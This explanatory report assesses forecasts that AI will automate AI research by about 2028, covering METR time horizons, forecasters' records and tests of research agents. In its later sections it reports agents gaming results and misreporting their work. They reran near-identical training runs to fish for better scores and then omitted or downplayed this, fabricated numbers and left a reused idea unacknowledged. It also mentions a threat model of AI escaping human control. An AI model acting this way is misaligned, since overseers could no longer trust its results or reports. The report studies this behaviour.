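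### More papers, less understanding

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe another problem, the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, while by most measures progress has slowed. AI makes papers much easier to write, so if careers depend on the number of papers, scientists may write more of them without making more discoveries. Scientists may also end up with similar ideas because they consult similar models.

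There are early signs of this. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by James Evans and co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI publish more papers, receive more citations and on average are promoted sooner, but that research using AI covers a smaller set of more topical questions. These are correlations, and may arise because ambitious scientists in fashionable fields adopt AI first. A more immediate problem for publishers is that careful human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck that makes publishing slower and more expensive, according to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*.

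Narayanan also thinks that people who want to automate science misunderstand what it is for. He argues in the keynote that human understanding is part of the purpose, and that research that goes straight from problem to solution loses it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes a related point about the 372 mathematics problems on which an OpenAI model made progress in October. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do a lot with them, some of it practical. The exception he allows is that people might leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

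The paradox applies less clearly to AI companies than to universities. A company can see within weeks whether a new training method produces a better model, and it does not have to reward its staff for publishing papers. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether companies that rely on AI-led research will run into the problem.

### How the world could matter less

As part of his case, Narayanan argued in July that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The October mathematics results, which Aaronson credits with "clever new ideas", make this claim hard to defend, at least in a field where a proof can show that an idea works. In the note on Anthropic, Narayanan had already acknowledged that AI might soon overcome its weaknesses in creativity and judgement. He now relies more on the production-progress paradox and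 on the work between tasks.

AI could become dangerous while clinical trials, factories and regulators still move at their old speed. For those who expect early automation, this is a better reply than insisting that trials will be quick. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in a November interview with Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If nobody slows down, he sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

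*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post from May, similarly accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but says this is the wrong question. That objection is fair for international security, because a country could gain a decisive advantage from one field limited mainly by computation, even if cancer research went no faster.

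Narayanan does not rule this out. He says the normal-technology account is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. He doubts that recursive self-improvement is a single achievement. A company could say that its AI had built a successor when the system had only tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI would be far harder. He still thinks a fully closed loop in which AI improves AI is an important target for regulation.

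The physical limits could also loosen. Even Erdil, whose median is 2040, expects AI to be able to control robots in 2027 well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Running a new experiment is much harder than folding laundry, but if progress continued, laboratories would need fewer people for physical work.

The clearest evidence against the normal-technology view would come from a field with slow physical experiments. If AI made it several times faster to get from an idea to a working reactor part or an approved drug, without a large change in regulation, real-world constraints would be weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Drug trials may not provide that evidence until the 2030s. Software could provide it much sooner, if companies whose code AI writes began to give their users several times as much of what they want within a year or two, without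 first spending decades reorganising.

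## How earlier forecasts have fared and what surveys show

Nobody can check forecasts for 2028 yet, but several people and companies that expect AI to automate research soon have made earlier predictions whose dates have passed or are about to. So have many experts who expect slower progress. Both groups have made large mistakes, usually in opposite directions.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

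In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In its announcement, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote only that such systems could arrive that soon.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, posted that November, Ryan Greenblatt took the stronger wording literally. He noted that Anthropic seemed to be the only AI company with an official date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He worked out what the prediction would mean in practice and explained why he doubted it.

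So far his doubts have held up better than the prediction. AI arguably meets the standard in mathematics, one of the fields Anthropic listed, but Amodei's definition of powerful AI also requires a model that can work alone for days or weeks in most fields. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models succeed only half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or about three working days, and most of those tasks involve software. However, the companies have stronger unreleased models, and early 2027 has not come yet.

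Anthropic has kept the date but weakened the claim from "expected" in 2025 to "plausible" in its current Roadmap. Amodei's own date has slipped a little, since in January 2026 he gave a "decent chance" that it would happen in the next one to two years. In March 2025 he also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was badly wrong for the world as a whole, but in 2026 Narayanan reported that many companies had AI write nearly all their code, so Amodei may have been only about a year early for those companies.

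Others had chosen 2027 before Anthropic did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post, rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

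### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives numerical predictions for specific dates. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares the real pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. The overall score was about 0.65, where 1 means that events were on schedule and 0.5 means that they were moving half as fast.

The individual results varied a lot. The authors had expected the best score on the software test SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, above the $18 billion they had predicted. The score for time horizons was 1.04 using a typical run of their forecasting model, or 0.66 using the graph they had published, which contained an error. How to average the results was also a judgement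 call. Counting each prediction separately would have given 0.75, but nearly half of the predictions concerned compute, so the authors averaged by category.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Some of that improvement may come from dropping several old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They acknowledged that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and that the leading American companies had weaker security than in the scenario. Their biggest error was about public concern, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

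The group's forecasts have changed far more than these grades suggest. In February 2026, Eli Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s. In August, Lifland still thought an old personal estimate of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the original group model's date of December 2028. By November, Lifland and the group's other forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

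These forecasts are not strictly comparable, because until August the authors had not made clear whether they were allowing for a deliberate slowdown. They now assume there won't be one. But this difference can't explain most of the change, and a median that moves by several years in nine months shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI is the only one of the three that says it has met its date. OpenAI (2025) announced the goal in an October livestream, where Jakub Pachocki described AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. The chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that "we have set goals and missed them miserably before". The Decoder reported that by March 2026 Pachocki was describing the intern as a system that could do tasks that would take a person a few days. When OpenAI declared success in September,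 it added to the definition that the tasks would be well defined and that people would direct the work.

The final definition is easier to meet than the original goal. A system could do some well-defined tasks that take a few days and still not make the researchers noticeably faster, for example if they spent the time saved checking its work.

Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its researchers used AI. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more compute. One team had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents were solving so many of them.

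The success rates are a more direct test. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate is presumably lower for tasks that take a few days. But human interns need help too, so counting only unaided successes is a stricter test than OpenAI's definition requires. In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

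Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI was evaluating its own work and nobody outside could check it. That is true, but the figures OpenAI published were not especially flattering. The claim to have built an intern seems fair by OpenAI's definition. It is weak evidence about the March 2028 goal of an automated researcher, because that system would also have to choose its own questions, and OpenAI's staff still did nearly all of that in September.

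### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly surveys a large panel about AI. Its *Wave 2* (2025) ran in August and September 2025 and had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists or worked in industry. The rest were economists and research staff at policy think tanks.

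*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. Several forecasts have since proved too low. The table below also includes one from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) held with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What happened |
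|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | 2022 | AI systems did so in July 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040: experts 60% | August–September 2025 | The Riemann hypothesis fell in November 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test: experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
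| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | April–May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed |

Some of these misses are worse than others. One reader pointed out that the programming test in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had only 15 problems, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks was GPT-5.2 solving five problems where the experts expected about two. The Millennium forecast was not strictly wrong, since a 60% chance by 2040 leaves room for an early solution. But if the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026.

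In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Kinniment and colleagues now find that the usual 50% time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon had grown that fast since May, it would already be about 12 hours. The true figure may be lower because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but the experts' 2030 date already looks far too late.

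The panel's long-range forecast is much harder to test. The same survey defined AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

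AI could automate AI research long before it met this standard, which includes every office job, so these dates don't directly contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2028. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that in an earlier round, the panel gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would be outperforming people in software engineering and solving major medical problems on its own. However, respondents had to spread their answers over three scenarios and couldn't reject all of them.

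The panel has changed its views only a little after so many surprises. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes may be too small, but they would make sense for an expert who thinks test scores are little help in predicting how soon AI will change ordinary work.

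### A crowd that expected fast progress

People who expect fast progress have predicted test scores better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts nearly matched the results on a test of machine-learning research (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual) and a test of very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). They guessed too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on hacking and computer use.

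The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from an out-of-date starting number in the survey, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, which almost nobody expected. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

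### METR's pilot study

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as additional computing power. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

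METR then asked both groups what they would think if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% and the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long research tasks made little difference to the estimates, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

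The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold. The experts mostly took such a speed-up to mean AGI, while the superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the worst outcomes.

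Only 18 people took part, so replacing a couple of them could have changed these medians a lot, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts weren't typical AI researchers, because METR chose them for their experience in research or in forecasting AI. The forecast is still open, since the last period that could count is 2027 and 2028. METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace makes 8% look low, but it concerns one company and a smaller speed-up than the one in the forecast.

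### Do companies exaggerate?

AI companies need to raise huge sums and hire scarce researchers, and forecasting that the most important technology in history is two years away helps them do both. This is a good reason to check their definitions carefully, such as what OpenAI means by an "intern", but a weaker reason to assume that their dates are too early.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year and about twice the $34.5 billion it had projected for 2027. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* had thought the AI companies' financial plans showed they didn't really expect AGI soon, because Anthropic's projection seemed far too low for a company about to create it. A company that systematically oversold its prospects would be more likely to miss its revenue targets than to exceed them a year early.

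Company leaders also give warnings that seem to hurt their business. On the day OpenAI published its figures on the intern, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Calling a product dangerously powerful can also be advertising, though that motive is harder to believe of someone who supports mandatory outside audits.

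The usual defence of company forecasts is that insiders see models before anyone else does, and this does give them an advantage of months. In the spring of 2026 Pachocki called AI progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, and the autumn's results in mathematics were a leap. But early access helps insiders much less in predicting 2028, and those at the same company still disagree about how far AI will take over research.

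Fundraising can't easily explain why the AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI, now gives an earlier date than OpenAI. But its forecasters are not fully independent of AI companies. For their August forecast, Lifland and colleagues used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues accept that the staff probably exaggerate, but argue that a constant exaggeration would not change the rate of growth much. That is right, but the exaggeration could easily have grown as AI became central to how the staff worked.

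### How large the errors have been

The forecasters who expected the fastest progress have mostly been slightly too early. Progress has run at 65–90% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted, so a change it expected within a year takes about 13 to 18 months. Broad panels have mostly made larger errors by predicting progress too late. Advances they expected in 2030 or later have sometimes arrived within a year or so. Even the first group underestimated revenue, though it overestimated how quickly the public and governments would react.

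Applying the *AI 2027* correction to current forecasts changes them little. A forecast date of July 2027 is seven months away, and if progress runs at 65–90% of the expected pace, the date would slip to November at the latest. This assumes that research automation will keep following the path forecasters have projected, which past accuracy on tests can't show. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

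## Whether AI can carry a research project from idea to result

The most direct way to test forecasts of automated research is to give an AI agent a whole project and have experts judge the result. Such tests are slow and expensive, so forecasters have mostly relied on time horizons, which suggest that AI will be able to do a month's skilled work within a year. But the agents that attempted complete AI research projects in 2026 did much of the practical work without producing research that experts would accept. AI has done better in mathematics, where it has solved famous open problems and a computer can check a proof.

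### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

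1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, the model would have an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on a task four times as long.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. The 50% success rate used to set a time horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another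 third and had mixed results on the rest.

For METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

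Measuring such capable models is difficult. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the previous set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. Discarding those runs removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours (less than two working days) to 11,400 hours (more than five working years), as R&D World reported. METR did not consider any of its numbers for the model robust.

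Harder tasks help, but they cost more. METR would have to pay a month's wages to time one person on a month-long task, and it would need several people to get a reliable average. By the time they finished, developers might have released a better model.

METR has also added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good tests is part of an AI researcher's job, so the failure there matters more for automated research than the one in philosophy.

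### From 27 hours to a working year

If time horizons keep doubling at the same rate, one can calculate when they will reach a given length. A working month is about 167 hours, six times the current horizon of 27 hours, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 74 times the current horizon, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings. The table compares METR's latest doubling time with the seven months it found for 2019 to 2025.

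| Time horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | About 9 months: late summer 2027 | About 18 months: mid 2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | About 22 months: autumn 2028 | About 43 months: mid 2030 |

The faster column fits well with forecasts of automated research by 2028. But it assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before, which hasn't always been true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

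Some of the progress between 2023 and early 2025 looks faster than it was, because models crossed the easy stretch in those years. This affects the recent trend less, since Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length outside that stretch. But nobody knows whether that pattern continues for tasks that take months, because METR has so few of them.

Even a one-year time horizon would not make a model a researcher. METR says the people it times are like new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. An experienced researcher would often need much less time, so a task that METR counts as a day's work may take them only a few hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic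 tests.

A 50% success rate is also low for work in which each step depends on the last. If a project has ten steps and an agent has an even chance of completing each, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Agents can do far better if they notice a failed step and try again, as they can when a program crashes. Retrying helps little when an experiment runs perfectly but answers the wrong question, because the agent may not notice the failure.

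### How OpenAI's agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI has figures from its own researchers' actual work, which METR's tasks only imitate. OpenAI reported on 18 November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

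These rates are estimates. OpenAI said in September that an AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures are also grouped by estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes agents look better, because it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether a research idea was good. Researchers also give agents jobs they expect the agents to manage, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

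If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is even larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the lengths of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and found that estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the METR figures from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

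Some of the gap comes from what each organisation counts as success. If a researcher steps in because they've changed their mind, OpenAI would no longer count the task as completed without help. Real tasks also depend on old code and on decisions nobody wrote down, whereas METR gives its agents everything they need.

October's agents scored 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, higher than March's agents had scored on tasks half as long. The length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, so the gap doesn't show that progress is slow. On METR's latest trend, that length would have nearly quadrupled. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, which is a reason for caution in applying that trend to work that has to succeed most of the time.

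Serving code is engineering, so the low score for it counts against the idea that AI has mastered engineering and lacks only taste. Such code has to work with a large existing system and be fast as well as correct, while an agent monitoring a run mostly has to recognise familiar problems.

Agents do best when the procedure already exists. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find the training settings, choose the chips and run the script for Luna's post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but running an existing training procedure is much easier than inventing a new one.

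### Papers written by AI

Sakana AI's The AI Scientist was an early attempt to automate a whole research project. It came up with ideas, edited template code, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found weak literature reviews and frequent failed experiments. The second version produced the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review at a workshop, according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026).

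Sakana sent three papers produced by its software to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, someone who submitted three ordinary papers would have two accepted on average and a 97% chance of at least one. Sakana showed that software could go through every stage of a project, but not that it could do good research.

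Peer review is also a noisy test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers. A second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

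Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked people who had spent months on a question to judge an AI's answer to it. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

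The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed research directions much like the original authors'. They rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours they gave up their most ambitious goals, and they never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

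The agents sent drafts of their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So AI could recognise much of what was wrong with the research, but the agents couldn't work out how to fix it.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that the study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early choices. Developers might be able to fix the second problem without changing the model, for instance with software that makes an agent start from scratch every day. One commenter similarly said that the test measured the surrounding software as well as the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all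 the same failures appeared.

The test covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents would succeed. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents of 2026 also fell short on broader tests. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) gave agents the data behind 40 published papers from ten sciences but hid the papers. The best agent averaged 21.5 points, where 50 would mean matching the original paper. In November, five models missed the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required them to develop their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

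### Inventing a training method

In the InnovationEval test, Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training method, a task closer to what an AI company would want from an automated researcher. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 100 chips for 30 hours. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

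Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol made a small one, apparently by copying older methods it had already learned. On a generous assessment, this was 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements that came from outside the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%.

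The main excluded trick was to exploit chance by repeating almost the same training run and keeping the best result, which the models did when they struggled to make progress. Two nearly identical runs can get different scores, just as two polls of the same voters can. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even though the method hasn't improved. Both models' transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained).

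In their reports, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol left them out. Both models described their own methods in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had used. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Some of the models tested had access to the answer, a technique called SDPO. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it searched the starting code for "SDPO". It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning where the idea came from, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 was given the text of the paper and also fell short of the original result. So a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem,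 because even with a good idea available, these models couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can't yet carry out a whole research project, but the test is narrow. It covers one invention and a few attempts, and newer models have since replaced the two that were tested without prior exposure to SDPO. Epoch AI also chose SDPO with hindsight, after it had succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try don't lead to a method as good, and it would be useful to know how many researchers would find one with 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI can't repeat the test with newer models that have been exposed to SDPO, so it will need new papers.

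### Reports that people can't trust

Like Owen and Bye, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found misleading reports. They examined 135 papers that AI agents wrote in a test on open scientific problems. They found integrity defects in 114, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Six of the nine agents produced no papers that passed the integrity review. The study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), cites earlier work by Chen and co-authors, who found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of their coding agents' tasks.

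Some agents misreport their results far more often than others, however. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that the reported numbers didn't match the real output in 77% of papers written by Kimi Code, 31% by Claude Code and 5% by Codex. This gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce fabrication without a breakthrough. But even though Codex reported its results more accurately, most of its experiments were too small to support much of a conclusion.

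*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* cites research that found reviewers are much better at catching misused measures or results selected after the fact when they can see the code and the record of the agent's work as well as the finished paper. Checking all of this takes time. If an agent finishes a 20-day project in one day but checking it takes another five, the work goes about three times as fast instead of 20 times. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, as the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS test did, but a company would first need to know how often they miss a false result.

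### The parts of a project that agents can do

Agents can now do useful work at every stage of AI research, but they also fail at every stage. The table follows the six stages in Epoch AI's list of research tasks.

| Stage | What agents can often do | Where they still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Suggest directions that experts find promising | Knowing when to persist and when to start again |
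| Design | Plan and revise experiments | Choosing data good enough to answer the question |
| Build | Write the code for experiments | Complex existing systems, and getting the full benefit of a new method |
| Run | Launch and monitor training runs | Making good use of the time and money available |
| Analyse | Find faults in a draft | Correcting those faults, and separating real gains from luck |
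| Communicate | Write a complete paper | Reporting accurately what they did |

In most of the failures in the last column, nothing crashes and no test fails, so the agent gets no clear signal that it has gone wrong. This is also why success on automatically scored tasks is an uncertain guide to the rest of research.

AI companies may not need agents to overcome all of these failures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can speed up work whose improvements a program can measure, such as making models more efficient. They don't yet know whether open-ended research is essential to recursive self-improvement, but they doubt that gains on measurable tasks alone would lead to explosive progress. If they are wrong, a company could speed up AI development enormously with agents that still couldn't write a good research paper.

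## How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI agents can speed up researchers even if they can't finish a project alone. Most figures that AI companies publish measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR is much less sure how much of the speedup is due to AI.

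### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* that Anthropic disclosed both figures in a securities filing.

Neither figure measures how much research has sped up. An engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day might now write 10 while Claude writes the other 90. Claude's share would be 90%, but the total would be the same as before. The factor of 45 measures only growth in code, and a company could write 45 times as much code without finding better ways to train a model any sooner.

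Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The estimate is for August, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and covers work that people still supervise. If this 26% took people no time and AI gave no help with the rest, researchers would have only 74% of their old work to do and would finish the whole workload 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work or if Claude leads side projects that nobody would otherwise have done.

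### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to calculate researcher uplift from an earlier figure. In the second quarter of the year, Anthropic's contributors had merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest formula is

*U* = *M*^*β*

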